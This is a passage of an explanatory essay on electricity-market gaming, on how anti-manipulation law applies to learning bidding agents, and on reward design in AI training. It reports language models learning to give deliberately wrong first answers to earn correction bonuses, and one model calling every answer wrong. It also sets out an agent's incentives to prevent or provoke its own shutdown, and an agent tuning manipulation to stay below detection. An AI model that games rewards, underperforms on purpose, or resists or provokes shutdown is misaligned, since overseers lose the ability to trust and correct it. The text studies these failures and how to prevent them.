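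Their player was a company that managed the charging of 15,000 electric cars at two points in the network. Its connections could carry 12 and 6 MW. The operator could reduce each to 2 MW for a few hours a day, but had to decide whether to do so before the day-ahead auction. The company then chose a charging schedule, and the operator paid it €100 per MWh to reduce charging where the schedule overloaded the network.

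The researchers compared an operator that ignored the possibility of gaming with one that expected it. The first operator limited the connections between 2 pm and 4 pm, when cheap electricity would have made many cars charge at once. But the company had the best opportunity for gaming between 5 pm and 7 pm, when many cars had returned home and other households were using a lot of power. The second operator predicted the company's response, so it could set limits at times when they were more effective.

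| Hours a day in which the operator could limit each connection | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in redispatch cost, gaming not anticipated | 11.2% | 24.4% | 27.5% |
| Reduction in redispatch cost, gaming anticipated | 17.5% | 31.0% | 43.1% |

An allowance of 15% averages 3.6 hours a day, so three hours is realistic for regular use, but not five. Additional hours helped the operator that anticipated gaming much more than the one that did not.

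The company's costs stayed about the same when the operator did not anticipate gaming and fell by 2% when the operator did, because the limits prevented some bets that would have lost money. The simulation covered 27 June 2023, the day gaming backfired. The company had expected to save about €404, but day-ahead prices turned out close to the €100 it received for redispatch. Bidders act on the profit they expect, so a gamble that fails can still overload the network.

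The savings come from a single day, and van der Holst and colleagues treat them as upper bounds because both sides in the model know each other's aims and equipment. An operator that had to guess would set some limits in the wrong hours. Still, the operator could save 24.4% without predicting gaming, which makes that figure more useful to a real operator than the 31.0%.

### Britain keeps one price

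The most thorough remedies are also the hardest to adopt, because they change who pays. Splitting the zone in the example would raise the southern price from €60 under honest bidding to €80. Customers' total cost, including redispatch, would fall from about €71 to €53 per MWh once they received the revenue from the line. But they would see the higher price immediately, while the refund would depend on a later decision by a regulator. Northern owners would lose money with or without the refund, and many built their plants expecting a national price.

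In July 2025, the British government decided against dividing the country into price zones. Norton Rose Fulbright's *REMA Summer Update* says it did so for simplicity, to avoid regional price differences and to preserve investors' confidence. The UK government's *Review of electricity market arrangements (REMA) summer update 2025* (2025) argues that a reformed national market makes investment cheaper and simpler, which lowers bills.

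The UK government's *Reformed National Pricing (RNP)* (2026), published in April, sets out the government's alternative. A national plan will guide where companies build power plants and storage, with a final version due in autumn 2027. The government also wants to speed up new lines, use existing ones more fully and require generators' notifications to match what they have sold. Decisions on the market rules were due from the second half of 2026.

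Constraint costs are likely to rise before these measures take full effect. The government puts the cost of thermal constraints at £1.34 billion for 2024/25 and warns that it could peak at around £7 billion in 2030. Finishing three transmission projects a year early could cut that peak by about £4 billion. The plan's additional measures against constraints might save up to £1 billion in 2030.

New lines would reduce opportunities for gaming. But the national price leaves the gap between *P* and *R* in place wherever a bottleneck remains, so Britain will still rely on Ofgem's licence conditions. The government also plans to trial cheaper or free electricity in parts of Scotland and the East of England when there is surplus wind. This could encourage people to use more power behind a bottleneck, but it wouldn't change the price a Scottish generator gets in the day-ahead market.

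The supplier Octopus Energy told a parliamentary committee that such local discounts imitate zonal pricing without its full benefits, and that the alternative reforms were badly delayed. Octopus is not neutral, and the government has since published the delivery plan that Octopus had criticised as late. Octopus's complaint about the national plan for power plants is still partly justified, because new plants take years to build and the plan can do little about the expected peak in 2030.

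### Germany refuses to split

The EU has been reviewing its bidding zones for several years. ACER (2025), the EU's agency for energy regulators, had selected alternative zones for study in Germany, Sweden, France, Italy and the Netherlands. In April 2025, the grid operators recommended dividing the German-Luxembourg zone into five. According to Bloomberg's *Germany Denounces Calls to Break-Up Power Market Into Zones*, they estimated savings of up to €339 million a year, or about 1% of Central Europe's system costs.

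The German government replied that the study systematically overestimated the benefits. That September, ACER's *Electricity system operators’ bidding zone study significantly underestimates the benefits of reshaping* (2025) concluded the opposite and put the benefits at €450–540 million a year for splits of the German zone combined with a change in the Netherlands. ACER argued that the operators had assumed more cross-border cooperation in solving congestion than exists, which made the current zones look better than they are. It also criticised their estimate of the cost of changing the zones.

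Even ACER's figure is small compared with the €3,071 million that German operators spent managing the grid in 2025. Germany also has less to gain than Britain from curbing gaming, because its cost-based payments already make the game unattractive for conventional plants. The case for a German split depends mainly on better use of plants and lines.

Clean Energy Wire's *Grid operators recommend splitting German power price zone, industry disagrees* reports that industry and party leaders in southern Germany opposed a split because they feared higher prices. In December 2025, the government formally refused to split the zone. Nuc, in *Germany Maintains Its Single Electricity Price Zone*, attributes the decision to concern for federal unity, a liquid market and competitive industry. The government instead offered an action plan, which Clean Energy Wire describes in *Germany continues to reject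 power price zone split*. The plan includes building lines faster, using existing ones better and cooperating more closely with neighbouring countries on redispatch. It may also introduce variable grid fees for large batteries.

The refusal may not be final. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the European Commission in its *BZ Study Public Webinar* (2025) as a possible last resort if member states can't agree. Table.Media's *Electricity price zone* (2025) reported that the Commission would probably examine the German zone until at least the second half of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision yet, so Germany keeps its single price for now.

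The remedies differ in how well researchers have tested them, and several have support only from a model.

| Remedy | Condition removed or weakened | Evidence | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodal pricing | Gap between day-ahead and redispatch prices | Costs of thermal plants fell 3.9% in Texas; no direct measurement of gaming | Regional price differences; gaming of side payments remains possible |
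| Smaller zones | Price gap across the new borders | Countries with several zones usually need less redispatch | Less liquid forward markets; some customers and plants lose money |
| Grid upgrades | Frequent bottlenecks and large price gaps | Italy's costs fell 94% in a year, with several possible causes | New lines take years to build |
| Cost-based redispatch | Owner's choice of redispatch price | Theory; Germany has no market-based period for comparison | Excludes most batteries and consumers; cheap plants have little reason to avoid surplus areas |
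| Payment for availability | Extra income from being called | In the model of Ehrhart and colleagues, no net relief | Attracts participants who add to congestion |
| Buying before the auction | Need for last-minute purchases | Holmberg's model | Operator must forecast its needs and may spend more itself |
| Local network charges | Gap between day-ahead and redispatch prices | Holmberg's model | Waste cheap power if they apply when lines have room |
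| Non-firm connections | Payment for being curtailed | A proposal from EirGrid | Investors bear the risk of late grid construction |
| Day-ahead connection limits | Free choice of schedule | Redispatch costs 24–31% lower on one simulated day | Customers lose capacity in some hours; part of the gaming remains |

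## Rules against manipulation when an algorithm does the bidding

Every redesign can still be exploited in some way, so regulators also prohibit manipulation. A general ban can cover unforeseen exploits, which a repaired payment rule can't. But legislators wrote these bans with human traders in mind. Suppose a company tells a learning agent only to maximise profit, the agent learns to play the inc-dec game, and nobody at the company notices. In the United States, the company's liability would depend largely on what it knew or should have suspected, while in the EU it would depend mostly on how the bids affected the market.

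### Fraud and a guilty mind

The California crisis made it evident that traders could manipulate electricity markets, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress gave FERC new powers in 2005, and FERC adopted its anti-manipulation rule the following January. The order, in the Federal Register (2006), lists what FERC must prove:

- The company used a fraudulent scheme, misled others about something it had a duty to disclose, or did something else that works as a fraud.
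- It acted with *scienter*, the legal term for a guilty state of mind. Recklessness is sufficient.
- Its conduct was connected with a sale or transmission of energy under FERC's jurisdiction.

FERC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the deception or lost money. It defines fraud broadly, as any action "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market". One of its examples is creating artificial congestion and then relieving it. Enron's load shift, in which the company declared demand that did not exist, fits that description exactly. The inc-dec game comes close, but the player's sale is real and binding.

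In *Regulating Electricity-Market Manipulation*, Evans considers the rule too narrow because its wording covers only fraud, and companies can also manipulate electricity markets without deceiving anyone. FERC therefore has to stretch the wording to reach such cases.

Scienter is the harder element to prove when an algorithm has learned the strategy. Some companies had asked FERC to delete the words about acts that "operate" as a fraud, because these might cover conduct without intent. FERC kept the words but confirmed that no part of the rule applies without scienter. An owner who does not know what its agent is doing acts neither knowingly nor intentionally, so the case would depend on whether the owner was reckless.

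FERC modelled its rule on securities law and noted in the order that appeals courts apply different tests of recklessness in securities cases. In some circuits, motive and opportunity to commit fraud can be enough, and the owner of a profitable bidding agent arguably has both. Other circuits look for conscious disregard of a risk. The circuit that includes California required detailed, strong evidence of deliberate recklessness or conscious misconduct.

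The owner would find it hard to remain ignorant for long, because they would keep earning money from plants that weren't running. Mondaq's *FERC Imposes Substantial Penalties and Disgorgement in GreenHat Case* describes how FERC inferred the trading firm GreenHat's scienter from circumstantial evidence, although one commissioner dissented. FERC could try the same against an owner who kept using an agent after seeing its results. The best-known American cases don't settle the question, because people devised the strategies at Enron, the paper mills and JPMorgan.

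A company might also argue that the market rules allowed its bids. FERC presumes that conduct is lawful if rules it has approved explicitly provide for it, but this presumption did not protect JPMorgan, even though all of its energy offers in California were within the permitted price range.

### When the effect is enough

The EU's ban is part of REMIT, its 2011 regulation on the integrity of wholesale energy markets. Manipulation under REMIT includes giving false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and securing a price at an artificial level. ACER's *Guidance on the Application of REMIT*, which advises national regulators but doesn't bind them, treats the effect or likely effect as decisive. So a company can manipulate the market without intending to or making a profit, although *attempted* manipulation does require intent.

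In one of its hypothetical examples, ACER classifies a faulty algorithm's orders as manipulation even though the company reports the error and loses money on the trades. Electricity for delivery between 11 am and noon has been trading at €36–44 per MWh. In the last minute of trading, the algorithm submits 39 buy orders at €70, which raises the closing price from €40 to €70.

On ACER's reading, the fact that an algorithm placed the bids is no defence against a charge of manipulation. Under REMIT, responsibility also clearly falls on a company or on people who took part in the decision, not on a program.

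The regulator would still have to show that the learned bids were misleading or the price artificial. An agent playing the inc-dec game serves its owner's interests, unlike the faulty algorithm, which acted against them. ACER says that an order may not be genuine if its price is uneconomical for the company, or if it offers more than the company needs to sell. An offer of €20 from a northern plant with a fuel cost of €60, made in the hope that the plant won't run, seems to meet both descriptions. The owner would reply that the offer makes economic sense once redispatch is included. Keeping a southern plant out of the auction might also count as manipulation, because ACER's definition covers some withholding of available capacity.

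An artificial price is harder to establish. ACER defines it as one that differs from the result of fair and competitive supply and demand, and tests for it by comparing the actual price with what it would have been without the suspicious orders. In the worked example with many small owners, they together raised the day-ahead price from €60 to €80 by playing the game. But removing any one owner's offers from the calculation would leave the price at €80, so each could truthfully say that its own offers had made no difference. If an owner's orders did secure an artificial price, the burden of proof shifts to the owner, which must show that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice.

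REMIT's definition of market manipulation has also widened. *The Regulation of Market Manipulation in the EU Energy Sector* (Berceanu, Cărăușan and Zorzoană, 2025) reproduces the original definition, which covered market behaviour only in the form of orders and transactions. The version in ACER's guidance, which includes the 2024 amendments, adds "any other behaviour relating to wholesale energy products". This could matter for agents like those in the 2021 simulation, which never placed a bid and earned money by switching loads on and off. ACER includes redispatch and local flexibility markets in REMIT's scope when participants trade wholesale energy products in them, but it isn't obvious that reactive power would qualify as such a product.

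No published REMIT decision appears to concern a strategy that a program learned by itself. The closest are three Spanish decisions from 2024, which ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) summarises. The regulator found that three companies had used bots to flood the intraday exchange with orders, most of them allegedly not genuine. The orders were meant to slow the exchange's software so that the companies' real offers would be first in the queue when new capacity to France became available. ACER describes the bots as tools for carrying out this plan and does not suggest that they discovered it. The decisions were open to appeal.

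### Duties before anything goes wrong

The 2024 amendments also added duties for companies that use algorithmic trading. The definition covers any program that sets the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention, so it includes a learning agent. The company must test and monitor its systems, set limits that prevent erroneous orders, and prepare for failures. It must also notify its national regulator and ACER, even if it bought the program from a vendor. The regulator can ask for a description of the trading strategy, its parameters and the company's controls.

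ACER reports that only 671 of 21,169 registered companies, about 3%, have declared that they use algorithms, while automated systems accounted for 70% of the volume traded on the exchange EPEX in 2024. The problem is somewhat smaller than the 3% suggests, because only 2,812 companies were active on organised markets in the first quarter of 2026. But even if all 671 were among them, they would make up less than a quarter of active companies.

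These duties focus on malfunctions. An agent that plays the inc-dec game sends no erroneous orders and does not disrupt the auction, so a company could test it thoroughly for faults without checking how it makes its profit.

The right to ask for a description may be more useful. ACER tells regulators to look for manipulative intent in trading plans and in the design or code of an algorithm. A regulator may find nothing in a learning agent's code except the goal of maximising profit, but could ask which earnings count towards that profit. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the day-ahead program withheld generation when its reward included later earnings from flexibility. An owner who leaves redispatch income out of the auction program's reward has at least not rewarded it for withholding generation to earn more later. Regulators could require this separation for such programs, though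 it would also stop a battery's owner from planning sensibly across markets.

From 29 October 2027, companies will also have to report which algorithm placed an order or concluded a trade. This should help regulators find out whether the same program behaves the same way for several owners.

### Attack or good business?

Before punishing a learned strategy, a regulator has to distinguish it from ordinary competition. Wolgast, Nieße and their co-authors (2021) call a strategy an economic attack if it raises the participant's expected profit, worsens the condition of the grid and recurs regularly. This definition does not depend on the agent's state of mind, and it fits what their own agents did.

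However, the definition is so broad that it includes behavior nobody would call an attack. For example, a Scottish wind farm that generates on every windy day earns money and regularly adds to the congestion on the lines to England.

The definition needs a baseline of normal behaviour. The researchers got theirs by comparing the agents with the same loads under ordinary demand. They admit that this comparison may not be possible elsewhere, and that an attack and rational market behaviour can be the same thing. For a gas plant, a regulator could use offers at fuel cost as the baseline. For a battery, the honest offer depends on the prices its owner expects later, including redispatch prices, so the baseline already includes the behaviour in dispute.

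In the title of a 2019 version of their paper, Hirth and Schlecht describe the game as "a consequence of inconsistent power market design (not market power)". If that is right, punishing the players seems unfair, because each small owner merely responds to two prices that the authorities chose to create. Punishment may also be ineffective, since the next owner's agent will learn the same strategy from the same prices.

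Companies remain responsible for the systems they use, even when someone else designed the market. The owner chose the agent's goal, collects the profit and can switch the agent off. A bad market design can make manipulation profitable, but it doesn't force companies to manipulate. Penalties can also change which strategies are profitable for an agent to learn, and simulated fines did restrain the language models in Garra's experiments. Whether penalties work in practice depends on their size and on how likely companies are to have to pay them.

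### The price of getting caught

Let *G* be the gain from a strategy, *p* the chance that a regulator detects and punishes it, and *F* the total payment if that happens, including any repaid gain. The penalty removes the average profit if

p × F ≥ G

Dividing *G* by *F* gives the lowest chance of punishment that would deter a company interested only in money. The table shows this ratio for four earlier cases, using the regulators' figures for the gain and leaving out legal costs and damage to reputation.

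| Case | Gain | Total payment | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $125 million | $410 million | 30% |
| Two Californian batteries | $2.9 million | $3.9 million | 74% |
| South Humber Bank | £19.4 million | £23.6 million | 82% |
| Rumford Paper | $2.8 million | $3.0 million | 93% |

Even the JPMorgan settlement would deter only a company that expected a regulator to catch it almost one time in three. Under the American rule, *p* also includes the chance of proving scienter, a guilty state of mind. If FERC detected half of all such schemes and could prove scienter in half of those, *p* would be 25%, and the strategy would still be profitable. The need to prove scienter also gives an owner a reason not to examine its agent closely. Under REMIT, an owner can be found to have manipulated the market even if it didn't know what its agent was doing, so it has more reason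 to check.

Europe's fines have been small so far. ACER counts just over €1.2 million in fines for all REMIT breaches in the year to March 2026, including a €1 million fine that the company could cut by 40% by paying early. If that year was typical, breaking the rules was profitable on average if total illegal gains in the EU's wholesale energy markets exceeded about €1.2 million a year, again leaving aside repaid profits and other costs. By comparison, five British generators paid about £78 million in 18 months under Ofgem's licence condition, which requires no proof of manipulation.

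National limits on fines can make deterrence impossible. Berceanu and colleagues list the limits that countries set under the original REMIT, which specified no amounts. Italy's maximum was €5 million, and Bulgaria's was 10% of a company's annual turnover. Suppose the owner of a 10 MW plant with a fuel cost of €60 per MWh plays the inc-dec game for 1,000 hours a year, selling at €80 and buying back at €20. It gains €600,000 on sales of €800,000. If it has no other turnover, the Bulgarian maximum is €80,000, which is too small to deter it without other penalties. If the owner must also repay the gain, the chance of punishment would have to be at least 88% under the Bulgarian limit and 11% under the Italian one. An owner with 400 MW would gain €24 million, so even with repayment, the Italian limit would deter it only if the chance of punishment was at least 83%. The 2024 amendments revised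 the sanctions, so national limits may change.

Nobody knows the chance of detection, but it is probably low for the inc-dec game. ACER (2026) said in August that regulators must be able to detect abuse whether trading is manual or automated, and it had 453 possible breaches under review at the end of June. At a workshop that month, 73% of 70 voters agreed that algorithmic trading calls for more automated surveillance, including with AI (ACER, 2026). ACER already tracks the number of orders per completed trade, which can reveal bots like those in Spain. An agent playing the inc-dec game needs only one ordinary offer for each hour of the auction, so it would not stand out.

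Fines also affect a learning agent only indirectly. South Humber Bank's owner began overcharging in 2019 and paid a penalty in 2023. An agent that learns from each day's profit would have been rewarded for this about 1,200 times before the first penalty, so the owner has to subtract an expected penalty from the reward during training. The agent will then look for the most profitable strategy given the risk of detection, which may be a milder form of the same manipulation.

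Suppose an agent can oversell up to 20 MW in each of 1,000 hours, at a gain of €60 per MWh. The company pays €2 million if the regulator catches it, and larger amounts are much easier to detect, so that the chance is (x / 20)² when the agent oversells *x* MW. The expected profit in euros is

60,000 × x − 2,000,000 × (x / 20)²

The agent does best at 6 MW, where the chance of detection is 9% and the company makes €180,000 on average. At 20 MW, detection is certain and the company loses €800,000, so a regulator who checked only that case would wrongly conclude that the fine works. To make 6 MW unprofitable, the payment would have to be more than 11 times the gain, compared with the 3.3 times that JPMorgan paid.

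## Rewarding an AI system for improvement

AI developers also reward corrections, though with a training signal instead of money. They may give a learning agent extra reward for getting closer to a goal, or a language model extra reward for fixing its own mistake. If the system loses less reward for making a mistake than it gains for fixing it, training can teach it to make mistakes.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

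A learning agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may explore for a very long time before it receives any reward. Developers therefore often add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for progress toward the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a particular place and rewarded it whenever it got closer. The study notes *reward shaping* (2021) identify the flaw as the lack of a penalty for riding away from the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting rewards each time it approached the goal.

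The problem arises with just two points, A and B, which are 10 and 8 metres from the goal. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses nothing for riding away from the goal. Each loop from A to B and back then earns 2, while riding from A to the goal earns 10 once. After six loops the agent has earned 12 and is still at A.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward and worked out which form is safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how good the state is. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns

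shaping reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later.

For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so A has −10 and B has −8. With γ = 1, riding from A to B earns −8 + 10 = 2 and riding back earns −10 + 8 = −2, so the loop earns nothing. The same holds for a loop of any length, because each potential is added once and subtracted once (a telescoping sum).

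If γ is below 1, a loop can still earn shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, riding to B earns 2.8 and riding back earns −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes a step later, so the loop earns 1.9. But standing still at A for two steps also earns 1.9. The table gives the total shaping reward for three ways the agent could spend the rest of time, assuming it can ride from B to the goal in one step.

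| Behaviour, starting at A (γ = 0.9) | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ride to the goal and stay there | 9.2 | 10 |
| Circle between A and B forever | 10.5 | 10 |
| Stand still at A | 0 | 10 |

The potential-based rewards always add up to minus the potential of the starting point, whatever the agent does, so the original reward for reaching the goal still determines which behaviour is best. The agent learns faster because it gets immediate feedback on each step.

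The theorem shows that a potential-based reward never changes which policies are best in a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. If γ is 1, the formula in the course notes *Inverse RL* doesn't apply to the state in which the task ends. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other extra reward, apart from a rescaling of the original one, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer who doesn't know how the environment works has no other safe choice.

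The guarantee covers the best policy but not the policy a particular algorithm finds in the time available, and it can't fix an original reward that was wrong. Useful advice can also be difficult to express as a potential.

### Teaching a model to fix its own answers

Developers want language models to find and fix their own mistakes, but models have often been bad at this. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve maths problems and then check its solutions for errors. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

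Rewarding the model for a correct second answer did not teach it to correct itself. Both answers improved, but the second did not improve more than the first. A model can earn that reward by getting the answer right the first time and then repeating it. On the training problems, this works as well as learning to find errors.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, each correct answer earns 1, and the second answer also earns a bonus for improvement:

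bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here *r₁* and *r₂* are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 10. A model that is right both times earns 2 in total, while a model that is wrong and then right earns 0 + 1 + 10 = 11. If training credited the first answer with the reward that came after it, a model able to solve the problem would earn more by getting it wrong first.

SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1. The bonus affects only how the model learns to write the second answer. Zhang and colleagues' simulated companies had a similar separation when the day-ahead program's reward excluded later income from flexibility.

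More generally, suppose that the first answer gets credit for later rewards with weight γ. Being wrong and then right earns it γ × (1 + α), while being right twice earns it 1 + γ. Failing first is more profitable if

γ × α > 1

SCoRe's γ is 0, so its large bonus gives the model no reason to fail first. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, a product of 0.8. The model has no reason to fail first at that setting either, and it went back to not correcting itself.

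The penalty in the first stage is another restraint. It keeps the model's first answer close to the original model's. This is meant to stop the model from tying its two answers together, but it also keeps the first answer from becoming much worse.

The results show no sign of weakened first answers. On the maths problems, SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy to 60.0% and second-answer accuracy to 64.4%. Without the bonus, first-answer accuracy was also 60.0%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4% with SCoRe, a difference of only two problems.

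### Models that learned to fail first

Other researchers have seen the failure happen. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, predicted it and then produced it. They trained models with one to one and a half billion parameters to write short programs and revise them. The reward for the whole exchange was

(r₂ − r₁) + w × r₁

where *r* is the share of tests that a program passes and *w* is a weight they varied. With *w* = 0, only the improvement counted, and training often increased it by making the first program worse. With *w* = 1, the first program drops out of the formula and the model did not learn to correct itself.

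They settled on 0.5, which halves the incentive to get the first answer wrong but does not remove it, since a wrong program followed by a right one still earns 1 and two right ones earn 0.5. Yet first-answer accuracy reached 45.0% on one test, close to the 46.4% of a model whose training left the first answer alone. Perhaps the model failed to discover this strategy because it was poor at repairs, fixing only about a fifth of its wrong programs. Deliberate mistakes would be easier to fix, but the model would first have to discover them by chance, as a bidding agent has to discover the inc-dec game.

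*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. The paper's model, which answers questions about images, wrote an answer and a correction in a single response. It received a reward of 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, and 0.75 for two right ones. After about 200 training steps, it began to state wrong answers after reasoning correctly, and then make trivial corrections. This destabilised training and eventually made the model worse at reasoning.

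In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart. A bonus of only 0.1 for improving on the first draft led to very poor first drafts. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report seeing the same exploit in their own code.

The table compares the rewards for whole exchanges. The last column assumes that a model that starts with the right answer keeps it, and that a failed repair earns no reward.

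| Reward | Wrong, then right | Right both times | Failing first pays if the chance of repair is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, if one total counted for both answers | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Cho and colleagues, *w* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Cho and colleagues, *w* = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Ding and colleagues | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |

Even 75% doesn't stop a model that has already worked out the answer, so making the bonus smaller doesn't solve the problem. The experience with 0.1 also suggests this.

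The error doesn't have to be real. In *PAG* (2025), a model judges its own answer before deciding whether to revise it. When the researchers stopped training the judging and answering steps independently, the model called every answer wrong, including the correct ones. Enron's load shift similarly relied on an overload that existed only in the schedules.

Cho and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Abbasloo and Cheng trained models with at most nine billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Their results show that training can produce the behaviour but give little evidence of how often it would appear in the largest models.

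### Practising on someone else's mistakes

Ding and colleagues kept their reward but changed which part of the response it could affect. At first, they trained only the correction, treated the answer before it as fixed, and penalised the model if its first answers drifted from the original model's. Later they trained first answers too, but only where the rewards for answering and correcting did not conflict.

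This leaves the model with few mistakes to practise correcting. Under ordinary training, at most 0.3% of responses contained a wrong answer that the model then fixed, even when the researchers inserted "Wait" to prompt it to check its work. To get more examples, they recombined existing responses. Eight responses, each with an answer and a correction, give 64 possible pairs, and many of these put a right correction after a wrong answer. The model could learn from these pairs without making errors on purpose, and its corrections improved on its first answers by a growing margin.

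Tang and colleagues had the model write one draft and then eight different revisions of it, and training favoured the revisions that scored above the group's average. All eight started from the same draft, so a bad draft gave none of them an advantage over the others. A later stage trained the model on the first draft and the revision together, and rewarding only the revision gave the best results.

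*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) goes further and rewards only the model's reflection, not either of its answers. When the model fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training reinforces the reflection. The stated purpose is to teach reflection as a general skill, but the method also avoids directly reinforcing a failed first attempt.

Abbasloo and Cheng train the first answer throughout and rely on the size of the rewards. Their model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges whether the objection is right, and answers again. The reward is 1 for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct judgment. The final answer counts double if both the first answer and the objection were wrong, because the model then has to find a new answer instead of choosing between two.

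A model that gets everything right earns a reward of 2.4. If its first answer and the objection are both wrong but it still finds the solution, it earns the same 2.4 (2 + 0.4). If the first answer is wrong and the objection is right, it earns at most 1.4. Getting the first answer wrong can therefore match the reward for getting everything right but never exceed it. The objection earns nothing, so training gives the model no incentive to make it weak and easy to dismiss.

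After training, average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for one model, Qwen3-8B, and from 27.0% to 36.9% for another, Gemma-2 9B.

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models with SCoRe, using the same bonus of 10. First answers improved again, to 55.3% and 32.9%. The Gemma figure is about four points below the other training methods, and around 5% of these first answers were in a format the checker could not read, compared with less than 2% for every other method. An unreadable answer would be an ideal mistake to make on purpose because it is easy to fix. However, accuracy varied widely between training runs, and SCoRe spends half its training keeping first answers close to the original model's, so these results are a reason to examine the unreadable answers but are not evidence of an exploit.

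### The same price in both directions

The bicycle, the language models and the northern power plants can all profit by going round in a circle. Each causes a problem, undoes it and ends up where it would have been anyway. If causing the problem costs *c* and undoing it pays *u*, each round earns

u − c

An agent that can repeat the cycle profits as long as *u* is larger than *c*. Electricity customers who inflate their baselines exploit the same gap, and an AI system could too if it were compensated for being shut down and could easily provoke a shutdown.

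| Cycle | Causing the problem costs | Undoing it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rewarded for progress only | 0 | 2 |
| Bicycle with a potential-based reward (γ = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Model that fails first, with SCoRe's rewards in one total | 1 | 10 |
| Northern plant under a single price | €0 | €60 |
| Northern plant under nodal pricing | €60 | €60 |

The last two rows use the earlier example, in which power is worth €20 per MWh in the north and €80 in the south. Under a single price, a northern plant pays nothing to use the full line, so the €60 per MWh it gains by buying back is profit. Under nodal pricing, the plant in effect pays €60 per MWh to use the line, and buying back only returns that €60.

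Potential-based shaping does the same with reward. An agent loses exactly as much reward for a step away from the goal as it gains for the step towards it, just as adding to the flow over a full line costs as much as relieving it earns.

SCoRe's bonus has half of this structure. Suppose a right answer has a potential of 10 and a wrong one has a potential of 0. The bonus is then the change in potential from the first answer to the second, but SCoRe does not penalize the earlier step from no answer to a wrong one. Scoring both steps the same way would also give the model 10 points for a right first answer. A wrong first answer would then forfeit those points, and correcting it would only earn them back.

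Developers have a reason not to do this. Over the whole exchange, the two rewards would add up to 10 for a right final answer, however the model got there. Ng and colleagues' theorem is reassuring because shaping of this kind can't change which behaviour is best, but SCoRe's bonus is meant to make correcting an answer more attractive than repeating it. In Cho and colleagues' run with *w* = 1, the model had no incentive to fail first, and it didn't learn to correct itself. A grid operator doesn't face this dilemma, because it doesn't want to train power plants in being redispatched and would prefer a schedule that needs no correction.

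Equal charges also have to cover the whole cycle. California charged traders for overloading a line and paid them for relieving it, but Enron's "Death Star" scheme avoided the charge because half of its circular route ran over lines that the operator didn't manage.

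## Compensating an agent for being corrected or shut down

A grid operator that changes a power plant's schedule leaves the owner free to pursue profit the next day, but developers who correct an AI system may have to switch it off or replace its goal. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist this, even without a fear of death, because it achieves less of the goal once it stops running. For example, a program rewarded for delivering parcels can't deliver any after it is shut down.

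In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' corrections despite incentives to resist them. They studied the bluntest correction, shutting the agent down with a button. The agent and any helper programs it builds should obey the button, and the agent should neither stop people from pressing it nor get them to press it. Until the button is pressed, the agent should do its normal job.

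Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for tampering would still gain from keeping people away from the shutdown button, so it would search for methods that the penalty's definition of tampering had missed. JPMorgan did much the same after each of California's rule changes. A better solution would remove the gain, for example by compensating the agent for what it loses when it is corrected or shut down. The compensation is a number added to the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise.

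### Paying too little or too much

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, and the developers add compensation to the value of shutdown. The developers normally press the shutdown button with a probability of 50%. The agent can lower this probability to 10%, perhaps by hiding a mistake, or raise it to 90%, perhaps by deliberately making one. Either action reduces the agent's total value by 0.5. The table shows the average value of each choice to the agent.

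| Payment for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent a shutdown | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 11.3 |

If the agent is paid 8 for being shut down, it does best by preventing the shutdown, and if it is paid 12, it does best by causing one. Only a payment of 10 gives it no reason to do either. Overpaying can be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

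The payment can be slightly wrong as long as manipulation costs the agent enough. In this example, any payment between 8.75 and 11.25 is close enough. If manipulation cost only 0.05, the payment would have to be between 9.875 and 10.125. A more capable agent can probably find ways to influence people that cost it less, so the payment has to become more accurate as agents improve.

### Utility indifference

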